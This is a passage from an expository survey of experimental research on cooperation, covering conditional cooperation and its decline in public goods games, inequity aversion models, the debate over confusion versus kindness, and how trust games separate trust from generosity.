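Many people seem to be conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. This is hard to see in ordinary play, because players choose before they know what the others have done, and may be contributing to influence them. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a version of the strategy method that avoids both problems. Each player makes two decisions in a game that the group plays only once. The first is an ordinary contribution. For the second, the player fills in a table showing how much they would contribute if the other members gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

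The experimenter then picks one member of each group at random. The other three contribute the amounts they chose in their first decisions, and the selected member contributes the amount his or her table lists for their average. Either decision could cost a player real money, so players have a reason to take both seriously. A selfish player should enter zero for all 21 averages in the table.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the method with 140 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. They could begin only after everyone had correctly answered ten questions about the game. The students fell into the following types.

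| Type | Contributions in the table | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Rise with the contributions of others | 55% |
| Free rider | Always zero | 23% |
| Triangle contributor | Rise up to a point, then fall | 12% |
| Unclassified | Fit none of these patterns | 10% |

The students' tables did not differ significantly from those in the 2001 experiment. Fischbacher and Gächter also cite studies from several other countries, including a replication in Russia, that found both free riders and conditional cooperators. Half of the Zurich sessions began with the table and half with ten rounds of ordinary play. The order made no significant difference to the tables, so ten rounds of falling contributions had not turned conditional cooperators into free riders. Some researchers nevertheless suspect that part of what looks like conditional cooperation is confusion about the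 game.

Only 13 of the 140 students filled in tables that matched the others' average contribution exactly. On average, students offered about 1 token when the others gave nothing, and 0.425 tokens more for each token in the others' average. If the others gave 10 tokens each, the average student would therefore give about 5.2.

### How partial matching produces a decline

Partial matching can make contributions fall even if nobody learns or acts strategically. Suppose three players in a group of four each contribute 75 per cent of their groupmates' average contribution in the previous round, and the fourth always contributes nothing. The three start at 10 tokens each. Their groupmates' contributions of 10, 10 and 0 average 6.67, so each of the three contributes 5 in the second round. That lowers the average to 3.33, and each contributes 2.5 in the third.

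If a fourth partial matcher replaces the free rider, contributions still fall, though more slowly. Everyone sees an average of 10 and gives 7.5, then sees an average of 7.5 and gives about 5.6. Contributions hold steady only if all four players fully match each other. The table gives each conditional cooperator's contribution in these cases, and in a group where three players match fully but the fourth free rides.

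| Round | All match fully | All match 75% | Three match fully, one free rides | Three match 75%, one free rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Three of the four players are following the same rule in the last round that led them to contribute in round two, though an observer who saw only the last round might take all four for free riders.

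Fischbacher and Gächter tested whether this process could account for real contributions. Their students also played ten ordinary rounds, in new groups each time. In each round they guessed what the others would give, and they received a small payment for accurate guesses. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by an average of about 0.64 tokens per round.

Contributions might have declined because students became more pessimistic with time, whatever the others did, or because they gave less than they expected the others to give. Their stated expectations did not support the first explanation. A student's expectation was roughly a weighted average of their previous expectation (weight 0.57) and what the others had contributed in the last round (weight 0.42), so falling contributions lowered expectations with a delay.

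Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. When simulated players formed expectations as the students had but contributed as much as they expected others to, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When players followed the students' tables but expected others to repeat their last contributions, contributions fell faster than they had in the experiment. When players formed expectations as the students had and also followed the students' tables, contributions closely tracked the real decline. Partial matching therefore caused the decline, and the gradual change in expectations slowed it.

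Free riders had surprisingly little effect on the decline. When every simulated player used the average table, contributions fell in almost the same way as in the mixed group. If players in such a group started at 8 tokens and always expected the last round to be repeated, contributions would fall to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1 in the next three rounds, then level off near 1.7. The two simulations differed mainly in the last few rounds, when contributions in the mixed group kept falling.

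The tables predicted the average contribution better than they predicted individual contributions. The correlation between a student's average contribution in the table and in ordinary play was only 0.40. Students also gave more in ordinary play than their tables implied, especially in the first five rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some were trying to encourage cooperation, even though their groups changed every round. Their explanation of the decline implies that goodwill alone will not sustain contributions, even in a group without free riders, and that groups need further support, such as the opportunity to punish. Fehr and Gächter prevented the decline by giving players that opportunity.

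But partial matching does not explain the restart effect. If people based their expectations only on past play, the low contributions in round ten should lead them to expect little from others in round eleven, and so to contribute little themselves. A fresh start must raise either what people expect from others or how much they want to contribute. Andreoni suggested that partners might use the restart to try again to establish a norm of contributing at the highest level they had reached before.

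### Group loans in Sierra Leone

Laboratory games last an hour or two, which is too short to show whether cooperation declines in the same way over years. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) studies this question using the records of a lender in Sierra Leone. Between 2005 and 2011, the lender made loans to 1,589 groups with 7,108 members in total. The members, mostly women, ran small businesses such as market stalls and tailoring shops. Each group, typically of five people, shared each loan equally and repaid it together in monthly payments over six to twelve months. A member's share of the monthly payment was usually about a quarter of his or her expected profit. If the group failed to repay in full, none of its members could borrow again.

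Each member would therefore like the group to repay, but to contribute as little as possible themselves. A group that repaid well could take out another, usually larger, loan. Before each loan, the staff reminded members that they were responsible for each other's debts. The members and the rules stayed largely the same, so each new loan resembled Andreoni's restart.

The lender recorded how much each group paid but not which members paid. Sabin and colleagues measured cooperation by the percentage of the monthly amount that the group paid within 30 days. They also measured effort by how soon the group paid anything. A group scored 100 if it made some payment by the due date, 50 if its first payment was 15 days late, and 0 if it paid nothing for 30 days. This second measure depends less on whether members had enough money, because the lender accepted even very small payments.

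Contributions started high, fell during each loan, and recovered when the next one began. Among groups that went on to another loan, the percentage paid fell by an average of 0.64 points a month and rose by 4.24 points when a new loan started. Effort fell by 0.97 points a month and rose by 2.87 at the restart. The rebounds grew with each new loan but also faded faster. With all groups included and factors such as loan size and season held constant, the percentage paid fell by an estimated 1.7 points a month during the first loan and about 2.9 during the fifth.

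The faster decline is more striking because the lender refused further loans to many groups that paid badly, so the later loans went to the more successful groups. Sabin and colleagues also found the faster decline among the 197 groups that received five loans. Some selection remains in that comparison, because these groups had to do well on their first four loans to receive a fifth but did not have to do well on the fifth. However, the 53 groups that completed five loans and went on to a sixth also showed the pattern of decay and rebound.

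To find out why payments fell, the researchers interviewed 64 borrowers and nine staff members. In 91.4 per cent of the 35 groups they sampled, at least one member had paid less than a full share at some point. In 62.9 per cent of groups, someone missed a payment and later contributed again, while in 17.1 per cent someone stopped paying for good and left the others to cover the debt. Borrowers described members who had become "relaxed", "lethargic" or "tired of paying". Some had spent the money on themselves, and others became less willing to contribute when they noticed that fellow members were not paying their share, as conditional cooperators would.

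Sabin and colleagues conclude that the main cause was fading motivation, which each new loan revived for a while. Learning would not explain this recovery, or why groups still failed years after their first loan. The timing does not suggest a selfish plan either. The lender set no limit on the number of loans, so there was no known last round. A borrower who meant to cheat would have done best to pay nothing from the start, rather than pay for months and then lose access to credit anyway.

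Lack of money is a more serious alternative explanation, because a new loan brings cash as well as a reminder. But the effort measure showed much the same pattern as the payments, and payments often rose in the last months of a loan, when cash should have been lowest. Groups also had to keep part of each loan in a savings account for emergencies, and those that defaulted rarely drew on these savings. According to the interviews, groups often coped with thefts, medical bills and even a house fire, but struggled when a member became unwilling to pay.

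This evidence makes it unlikely that money explains everything, but the study cannot isolate the effect of the reminder. Every restart combined the reminder with new cash and a new debt, and 18 per cent of groups became smaller between loans, often because they had removed a member who did not pay. A stronger test would give some groups a reminder halfway through a loan and give the others none.

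The loans also differ from the standard public goods game because they have a threshold, so even a selfish borrower can gain by paying if the others have paid enough. Motivation may fade in the standard game too, but partial matching can produce the decline in contributions without any loss of motivation. People who tire of paying over many months also may not tire in the same way over ten rounds in an afternoon.

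## Do contributors care about others, or do they misunderstand the game?

More than half of the students in Zurich filled in their tables with contributions that rose with those of others. This pattern can account for the decline in contributions whatever the motive. A student may match the others because it seems unfair to let them pay, or because the student wrongly believes that matching them earns the most money. Many economists accept the first explanation and have built theories of social preferences on it. Other researchers, several of them biologists, defend the second.

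### Disliking unequal earnings

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal earnings, an attitude they call inequity aversion. In a group of *n*, the utility of player *i*, meaning how satisfied the player is with the outcome, is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − [αᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

where πᵢ is the player's own earnings and each sum runs over all the other players *j*. The first sum adds up how far the player is behind those who earn more, and α is the weight on being behind. The second adds up how far the player is ahead of those who earn less, and β is the weight on being ahead. A selfish player has an α and β of zero.

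Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind (α) at least as much as being ahead (β). They also keep β below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead over a partner. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would pay $1 to reduce a richer partner's earnings by $1.25.

Suppose such a player is in the game with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, and the other three contribute everything. By holding back one token, the player would keep 1 token and lose 0.4 from the fund, a gain of 0.6. But everyone receives the same amount from the fund, so the player would also finish one token ahead of each of the others, a discomfort equivalent to losing β tokens. Contributing the last token is therefore worthwhile only if β is at least 0.6, or 1 minus the MPCR. Anyone with a lower β free rides whatever the others do, because contributing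 a token means losing 0.6 to avoid discomfort equivalent to at most β.

One such free rider is enough to stop the other three from contributing. Suppose that they all contribute the same amount and one of them considers holding back a token. That player gains 0.6, and also catches up by one token with the free rider, which is worth α/3. The cost is to move ahead of the other two contributors, which comes to 2β/3. The player keeps contributing only if

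2β/3 ≥ 0.6 + α/3, or 2β ≥ 1.8 + α.

Because α is at least as large as β, this would require a β of 1.8 or more, and β is always below 1. Unequal contributions can't be sustained either, because the player with the smallest positive contribution has at least as much reason to cut it. Zero contributions are then the only equilibrium, even if three of the four players care a great deal about fairness. With an MPCR above two thirds, three players could keep contributing despite a free rider, provided they did not mind the free rider's advantage too much.

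Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have a lower one. The chance that four randomly chosen players all have a β of 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that nearly everyone will free ride, although many of them would rather cooperate.

### How one fair-minded player can enforce contributions

The prediction changes if players can pay to reduce each other's earnings. Suppose it costs 0.2 tokens to take away 1, and three of the players are selfish. If one of the selfish players contributes nothing while everyone else contributes 20, the free rider earns 44 and the others 24 each. The fair-minded player can pay 5 tokens to take 25 from the free rider, leaving both with 19. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so the threat prevents free riding if the selfish players believe it.

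They will believe it only if the fair-minded player would really prefer to punish. Each token taken away costs this player 0.2 and narrows the gap with the free rider by 0.8, but it also puts the player 0.2 further behind each of the two other contributors, who pay nothing. The total effect on inequality is worth α(0.8 − 0.4)/3, which exceeds the cost of 0.2 when α is above 1.5. For *m* punishers in a group of *n*, where taking away one token costs *c*, the general condition is that each punisher has a β of at least 1 minus the MPCR and that

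*c* < α / [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*m* − 1)(α + β)].

The condition is easier to meet when there are more punishers or when they care more about being behind (a higher α). This aversion to being behind, which makes people abandon cooperation in the ordinary game, also makes them willing to enforce cooperation when they can punish.

Under these conditions, the equilibria include everyone contributing everything, everyone contributing 10 tokens, and everyone contributing nothing. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contribution because it gives everyone the most while treating them equally. With their assumed values of α and β, about 61 per cent of randomly formed groups of four would meet the condition. In the experiment they wanted to explain, about 80 per cent of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment.

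### Warm glow and reciprocity

People may also contribute because they enjoy giving. James Andreoni, who ran the restart experiment, modeled this in 1990 and called it warm glow. In the simplest version, each token given brings the giver a fixed amount of satisfaction. With an MPCR of 0.4, as before, the person contributes if that satisfaction is worth more than 0.6 tokens, whatever the others do. Someone who cares only about how much others receive would cut a donation by the amount a tax already provided, but someone who enjoys giving would cut it by less.

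According to a third theory, people respond to intentions. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model assumes that people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. How kind an act is depends on what the person believed when acting. Giving 10 tokens may be kind if the giver expected nothing from the others and unkind if the giver expected them all to give 20. Rabin's model covers only two players who move at the same time. Fehr and Schmidt point out that if the model is applied to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, it allows the second player to cooperate even after the first has defected, which people almost never do. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger removed this problem in a 2004 model in which players revise their beliefs about each other's intentions as the game goes on.

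The theories make many of the same predictions about an ordinary public goods game, so experimenters have to change the game to tell them apart.

| Situation | Inequity aversion | Warm glow | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else chooses to contribute nothing | Contributes nothing | Contributes as usual | Contributes nothing |
| Dice make everyone else contribute 20 | Contributes if β is high enough | Contributes as usual | Has no kindness to return |
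| Dice make one person contribute nothing, and punishment is possible | May punish to reduce the gap | Has no reason to punish | Has no unkindness to punish |
| The other players are computers that earn nothing | Contributes nothing | Contributes nothing, unless the act itself still feels generous | Contributes nothing |

Sally Blount made a comparison of this kind in 1995 using the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Some people rejected unequal offers even when they knew that a random device had chosen the offer, as inequity aversion predicts. But people demanded significantly more when the other person had chosen the offer, so intentions also mattered. Fehr and Schmidt accept that α must then differ between the two situations. They left intentions out of their theory to keep it simple enough to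 apply to large groups.

### The dispute over testing inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt based their values of α and β on ultimatum games, then checked whether the same values fitted other games. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, objected that the ultimatum game does not determine these values closely enough. An offer of an equal split shows only that a person's β is at least 0.5, but Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6 for everyone who made such an offer. That is the minimum β for contributing with an MPCR of 0.4, as in the punishment experiment. If they had chosen 0.59, nobody would have been willing to contribute and the theory would have failed. They also had to assume that the people with the highest β had the highest α, which their ultimatum data could not establish.

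Shaked also thought that Fehr and Schmidt judged their theory too generously on the game without punishment. For typical versions of that game, their parameter values predict that 97 to 100 per cent of players will free ride, but 73 per cent did so in the last round. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the theory as a case study of what they saw as lax standards in the field. They objected that Fehr and Schmidt had used different parameter values in later papers on contracts.

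Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had called their comparison a crude first test and had never claimed that only one set of parameter values fitted the ultimatum game. They said they had reduced four types of people to two in the contract papers because the mathematics was otherwise too tedious, and had used the same two types in all three papers. They also criticised Binmore and Shaked's preferred alternative, in which people bring social norms into the laboratory and the description of the game triggers one of them. They argued that this account can fit any result unless it has a rule for which norm applies. Binmore and Shaked answered that the reply challenged none of their factual claims.

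The reply does not solve the problem with 0.6. A theory that succeeds with one permitted value and fails with another has neither passed nor failed a test. But Binmore and Shaked did not show that inequity aversion is false. Fehr and Schmidt had suggested a better test in their original paper, which was to estimate each person's α and β in some games and use them to predict that person's behavior in others.

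Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) carried out such a test in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, with 61 students who each played four games. The researchers estimated α from the offers a student would reject in an ultimatum game, and β from how much of £20 the student would give up to make earnings equal. The students also played a two-person public goods game with an MPCR of 0.7, in which anyone with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing. The theory predicted the group's overall behaviour fairly well, but a student's α and β did not predict that student's choices in other games well. The researchers concluded that the theory seems to capture different motives in different games, which makes it more useful for summarising a population than for explaining why a particular person contributes.

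Equilibrium predictions also require players to anticipate each other's choices. Wolff (2017) found that many participants predicted others' choices poorly and that play therefore rarely reached an equilibrium. This was true even when participants were experienced, when games had only two players, and when people could look up the equilibria.

### Paying people by rank

All these theories assume that people understand what their choices will earn them. In the standard public goods game, a selfish player should contribute nothing, so any mistake such a player makes is a contribution and can easily be taken for generosity. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) tried to measure how much apparent cooperation consists of such mistakes.

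He had 120 students play ten rounds in groups of five, with 60 tokens each, an MPCR of 0.5 and new groups every round. A third played the ordinary game. Another third were paid by rank, with 95 cents in each round for the person who earned the most in the game and 65 cents for the one who earned the least. Free riding was still the best strategy, because it led to a higher rank. But the five payments always added up to $4, so the group could not gain anything by cooperating. Since seeing their rank might itself change how people played, the last third saw their ranks but received ordinary pay. The table gives the share of students who contributed anything.

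| Condition | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 80% | 75% | 55% | 72% |
| Ranks shown, ordinary pay | 90% | 65% | 35% | 57% |
| Ranks shown, pay by rank | 65% | 20% | 8% | 26% |

Andreoni attributed the contributions students made when paid by rank to confusion, since they had so little reason to be kind. He attributed the gap between the last two rows to kindness, because the students in those rows saw the same information and differed only in how he paid them. By this estimate, 33 per cent of cooperation was due to confusion and 43 per cent to kindness. The remaining 23 per cent, which disappeared when students saw their ranks, could have been either, because seeing a rank may clear up a misunderstanding but may also make people want to win.

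Confusion accounted for 81 per cent of cooperation in round one, 27 per cent in round five and 14 per cent in round ten. Kindness grew at first and then shrank. Andreoni suggested that many students worked out the incentives, tried to cooperate anyway, and gave up when others did not respond. In a questionnaire after the last round, all but two students in each condition identified the choice that would earn the most. Since 22 of the 40 students in the ordinary game had contributed something in that round, most of those contributors probably knew that contributing would cost them money.

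Some kindness may also have remained when students were paid by rank. One gave everything away in the later rounds to "give others a chance", and Andreoni's method counted this as confusion.

### Playing with computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, removed kindness as a motive more directly, by grouping each participant with three computers and telling the participant about it. Contributions could no longer help another person, so Houser and Kurzban attributed them to confusion. Comparing these games with ordinary ones, they found, as Andreoni had, that confusion accounted for about half of all cooperation. But they disagreed with him about the decline in cooperation, which they found could be explained entirely by falling confusion.

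Another approach is to use games in which mistakes can lower contributions as well as raise them. Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010), in *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation in public goods games*, included games in which each person earned the most by contributing everything. Participants still held back some of their money, which reduced their own earnings. A person who contributes about half in every game can therefore look generous when contributing reduces their earnings, even if they aren't trying to help others.

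Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West took this further in 2013 with 236 people in groups of four, using MPCRs of 0.4 and 1.6. In one condition, participants put coins into a "black box" that returned some money, without knowing that they were playing with others. With the lower MPCR, they contributed about as much as people who knew the rules of the public goods game. In another, Burton-Chellew and West drew attention to how contributions benefited the rest of the group, and contributions fell. They concluded that concern for others does not explain cooperation in the game.

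The two results are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who knows nothing about a black box has to try different amounts to find out what it does, while someone who knows the rules may give a similar amount out of kindness, so equal averages don't show that the two had the same reason. Contributions may have fallen because information about what others receive also shows contributors that free riders earn more than they do, and a player with a high α would respond by giving less.

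In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had 72 people fill in a contribution table for a game with computer partners that earned nothing. Anyone who understood the game and cared only about money and other people should have entered zero throughout. But about half were conditional cooperators, about the same share as in games with people. These conditional cooperators were also more likely than the free riders to misunderstand how to earn the most. Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler had found a similar share of conditional cooperators in 2010, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*.

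These samples were small, but a far larger experiment produced a similar result. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports that 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would. When playing with computers, 83 per cent contributed, and they gave computers 89 per cent as much as they gave people.

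If the tables partly measure confusion, the simulations by Fischbacher and Gächter remain accurate, because they require only that people act as their tables indicate. But the usual interpretation, that fair-minded people contribute less because others do, becomes less certain. An experiment with 616 participants at a Swiss university tested it by separating information about players' own earnings from information about others' contributions, which players usually receive together. The first made contributions fall further, while the second had little or no effect. This suggests that people were learning what paid best. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* likewise attributes the rebound in contributions after a surprise restart to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

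### What these tests can establish

Most experimenters try to exclude confused participants by asking control questions before play begins. A typical question gives everyone's contributions and asks what each player would earn. A participant can answer correctly without noticing that free riding always earns more. Fischbacher and Gächter's ten questions therefore cannot rule out confusion, and Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that people who had passed such questions still misunderstood the game.

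Asking people directly which choice earns them the most is a better check, but a wrong answer does not prove that confusion caused the contribution. A person who thinks in terms of the group may name the choice that earns the group the most. People who intend to match the others' contributions could also pay less attention to what would earn them more. Experimenters cannot simply drop everyone who answers wrongly, because those who remain may be less generous as well as better at the game.

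People who contribute when their partners are computers have not necessarily misunderstood the payoffs, even though contributing lowers their earnings. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that contributions in their computer game reduced what the experimenters had to pay, so participants might have given to save the researchers money. People may also carry over a habit of matching what others give. And a table that lists every average contribution from 0 to 20 may lead participants to think that each line calls for a different answer. Since people can produce the usual pattern of contributions with computers, the pattern alone is not evidence of kindness. But contributions to computers do not show that people have no concern for human partners.

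Experimental conditions can also create confusion. Some researchers have reported that people cooperate more when they must decide quickly, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, point out that time pressure may also make people more confused, and that in this game their confusion would look like cooperation.

Recent replies have tried to reduce confusion and see how much cooperation remains. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments that gave participants extra training and asked them directly which choice would earn the most. Participants contributed significantly more with people than with computers, and the mix of contributor types also differed significantly. They concluded that social preferences are the main reason people contribute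 with human partners, and suggested that social norms explain much of what people give to computers. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, also reject confusion as an explanation of the usual contribution patterns.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues are good evidence that people who understand the game still contribute for the sake of others. But they cannot show that participants in earlier experiments, who had less training, understood it as well. The results fit with those from the 845 participants if ordinary instructions leave many people confused and better training helps them. In that case, the standard game gives too high an estimate of how much people care about others, even though many do care.

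A stronger test would combine training with a game in which players can mistakenly contribute too much or too little. Suppose the first 10 tokens a player contributes return more to the player than they cost, and the next 10 return less to the player but still benefit the group. A selfish player would then contribute exactly 10. Experimenters could confirm that participants know this, then have each fill in one contribution table for human partners and another for computers that earn nothing. If participants contributed 10 with computers but more than 10 with generous human partners, confusion could not explain the difference. If the two tables looked alike, with contributions scattered on both sides of 10, social preferences would explain little of the behavior. A third table, for human partners whose contributions depend on dice, would help separate a dislike of inequality from a wish to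 return kindness.

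## What does the trust game measure?

Money sent in the trust game is as hard to interpret as a contribution to a public fund. A first mover may send $5 hoping to get more than $5 back. But because the experimenter triples the money, a generous person might send it simply to give a stranger $15. Researchers who call the amount sent "trust" assume the first motive, and those who call the amount returned "reciprocity" assume that second movers are repaying a favour.

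### The 1995 experiment and its replications

Berg and colleagues had 32 pairs of University of Minnesota undergraduates play the game once under double-blind conditions. First movers sent an average of $5.16. Thirty of the 32 sent something, and five sent all $10. Second movers returned an average of $4.66, according to Cox, so first movers lost an average of 50 cents.

Second movers differed widely in how much they returned. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partners had sent. On average, first movers who sent $5 got back $7.17, and those who sent all $10 got back $10.20.

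Berg and colleagues then gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 had done. The summary showed first movers how many second movers had kept nearly everything, which could have reduced trust, but also that sending $5 had paid off, which could have increased it. First movers sent $5.36, hardly more than before. Second movers returned $6.46, giving the average first mover a profit of $1.10. The rise in returns was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a later replication, *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, found weaker and more mixed effects.

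First movers might send money because they have not thought about what a selfish second mover would do. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) tested this when they re-examined the 1995 experiment. They presented the information differently and used a questionnaire to prompt first movers to think strategically. To their surprise, none of these changes reduced the amount sent.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications involving more than 23,000 participants. On average, first movers sent 50 per cent of their endowments. In the 137 games with data on returns, second movers returned 37 per cent of the money available to them. Double-blind procedures made no significant difference, so a wish to impress the experimenter probably explains little of the giving. First movers sent less when chance decided whether they would be paid, when their partner was simulated, and when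 the experiment took place in Africa. Second movers returned less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the experimenter multiplied the money by a smaller number.

Such details make it risky to compare countries whose experiments used different procedures. *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin's earlier analysis of 84 games, attributed about 40 per cent of the variance in amounts sent and 30 per cent of the variance in amounts returned to differences in how researchers ran the experiments.

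Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, avoided this problem by using the same online game in six countries. Their 7,236 participants were representative by age, gender and income of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. First movers sent an average of 6 of their 10 units of currency, each worth a dollar, a euro or a similar sum. Five per cent sent nothing, 40 per cent sent half and 28 per cent sent everything. Japanese participants were more cautious, and 17 per cent of them sent one unit or less, compared with 6 per cent elsewhere.

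Second movers returned 34 per cent of what they held. This is more generous than it sounds because the total included their own endowment of 10 units as well as the tripled transfer. When a partner sent 5 units, second movers received 15 and returned about 9 of the 25 they then held. The most common choices were to return 5, so that the first mover broke even, or 10, so that both finished with 15.

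### Separating trust from generosity

Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is "a basic element of human behavior" and that people take it into account when they trust a stranger. Cox objected that the experiment could not establish either point, because generous people might send and return money without trust or a wish to repay a favour. He designed two further games to measure how much people would give without those motives.

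In the no-return game, the first mover again decides how much of $10 to send and the experimenter triples it, but the second mover cannot send anything back. A person who sends $4 in this game is willing to give up $4 for good, so sending $4 in the trust game would not expose them to a loss they would mind. If they send $7 in the trust game, they risk losing an extra $3 that they would rather keep if nothing came back. Cox counts only this extra amount as trust.

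In the no-choice game, the first mover makes no decision. The experimenter gives each pair the amounts that a pair in the trust game held after the first mover's decision. If a first mover in the trust game sent $6, for example, one player in the no-choice game starts with $4 and the other with $28. The richer player can then give money to the poorer one, but has no favour to repay. Cox did not tell participants that the starting amounts came from other people's decisions. If second movers return more in the trust game than they give in the no-choice game, he attributes the difference to reciprocity.

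Cox's 2004 study used different people for each game. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reports that first movers sent an average of $5.97 in the trust game and $3.63 in the no-return game. By Cox's measure, trust accounts for the difference of $2.34, or about 39 per cent of the amount sent. Second movers returned $4.94 in the trust game and gave $2.06 in the no-choice game, so reciprocity accounts for $2.88, or about 58 per cent of the amount returned. Both differences were statistically significant.

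EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, a summary on a teaching website, reports that 19 of the 30 first movers in the no-return game sent money, as did 13 of the 32 second movers in the no-choice game. The first movers' choices conflict with Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion. Both players started with $10, so anyone who sent money finished behind their partner, and the theory's formula predicts that people will send nothing in that situation, however much they dislike inequality. The 19 first movers must have had another motive, such as wanting to help the other person or to increase the pair's total earnings.

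*Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) repeated the three games with online workers. The table compares its averages with Cox's published results and an earlier set from his 2000 draft. First movers had $10 in Cox's experiments and $1 in the online one.

| Experiment | Sent in the trust game | Sent in the no-return game | Returned in the trust game | Given in the no-choice game |
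|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, 2000 draft | $6.00 | $5.81 | $7.17 | $5.10 |
| Cox, published 2004 | $5.97 | $3.63 | $4.94 | $2.06 |
| Mayo and colleagues | $0.62 | $0.36 | $0.63 | $0.54 |

In the draft, first movers sent almost as much when second movers could return nothing, and Cox concluded that there was no evidence of trust. With only 30 to 40 people in each game, chance can change the averages considerably. In the online experiment, the difference in amounts sent was significant, but the difference in amounts returned was not. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, found the same pattern among online participants in the United States. The evidence that first movers trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that second movers reciprocate. However, Mayo and colleagues used samples as small as Cox's and much lower stakes, so they could easily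 have missed a modest amount of reciprocity.

Cox's method also requires the assumption that generosity and trust add together. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, had the same people play both the trust game and the no-return game. Of their first movers, 24 sent less in the trust game, so subtraction would give them a negative amount of trust. The method may still be useful for comparing group averages, but it cannot reliably measure how much a particular person trusts.

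### Expectations and generosity

Ashraf and colleagues ran their experiment with 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States. The stakes were high, with $100 for each first mover in Boston, although the researchers paid only a few participants, chosen at random. First movers sent 45 per cent of their endowments on average, and second movers returned 27 per cent of what they received.

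The researchers also asked first movers how much they expected to get back, and most of those who sent money did not expect a profit. Of the 159 senders who answered, 36 per cent expected a profit, 26 per cent expected to break even, and 38 per cent expected a loss. Their expectations were fairly accurate, except that those who sent everything expected about 150 units back and would have received about 100.

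Expectations still explained more of the variation in amounts sent than generosity did. Personal characteristics, attitudes to risk and the order of the games together explained 15 per cent of it. Adding how much each person gave in the no-return game raised this to 31 per cent. Adding the share they expected back instead raised it to 58 per cent, and adding both raised it to 62 per cent.

Kovacs and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They measured generosity with a dictator game, in which one person divides 10 units with a stranger who has no say. In their full analysis, giving in this game explained 10.4 per cent of the variation in amounts sent in the trust game, and expected returns explained 4.5 per cent. Together, the factors they measured left 82 per cent of the variation unexplained.

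Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers asked about expectations. Ashraf and colleagues asked first movers how much they expected back from the amount they had chosen to send. Kovacs and colleagues point out that this answer depends on the amount sent, since people who send more can also get more back. Ashraf and colleagues reduced the problem by analysing the expected share instead of the amount, but someone who has just sent $80 may still give an optimistic share to justify the decision. Kovacs and colleagues instead asked everyone what they would expect back if they sent 5 units. The average answer was 9 units, almost exactly what second movers returned. Neither team paid participants for accurate answers, which may have made both measures less reliable.

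The order of the games also affects how much people send. In the experiment by Ashraf and colleagues, people who had already played the dictator games sent 37 units in the trust game, while those who started with the trust game sent 52. Measuring people's generosity first may therefore change the trust that the experiment is meant to explain.

### Risk and betrayal

Attitudes to risk do not predict behaviour in the trust game well, although sending money is a gamble and a person who avoids gambles might send little even to a partner who will probably repay it. Ashraf and colleagues found no significant link between the amount sent and choices between a sure sum and a 50 per cent chance of a larger one. Kovacs and colleagues found that people who chose riskier gambles sent slightly more, but their choice of gamble explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the amount sent.

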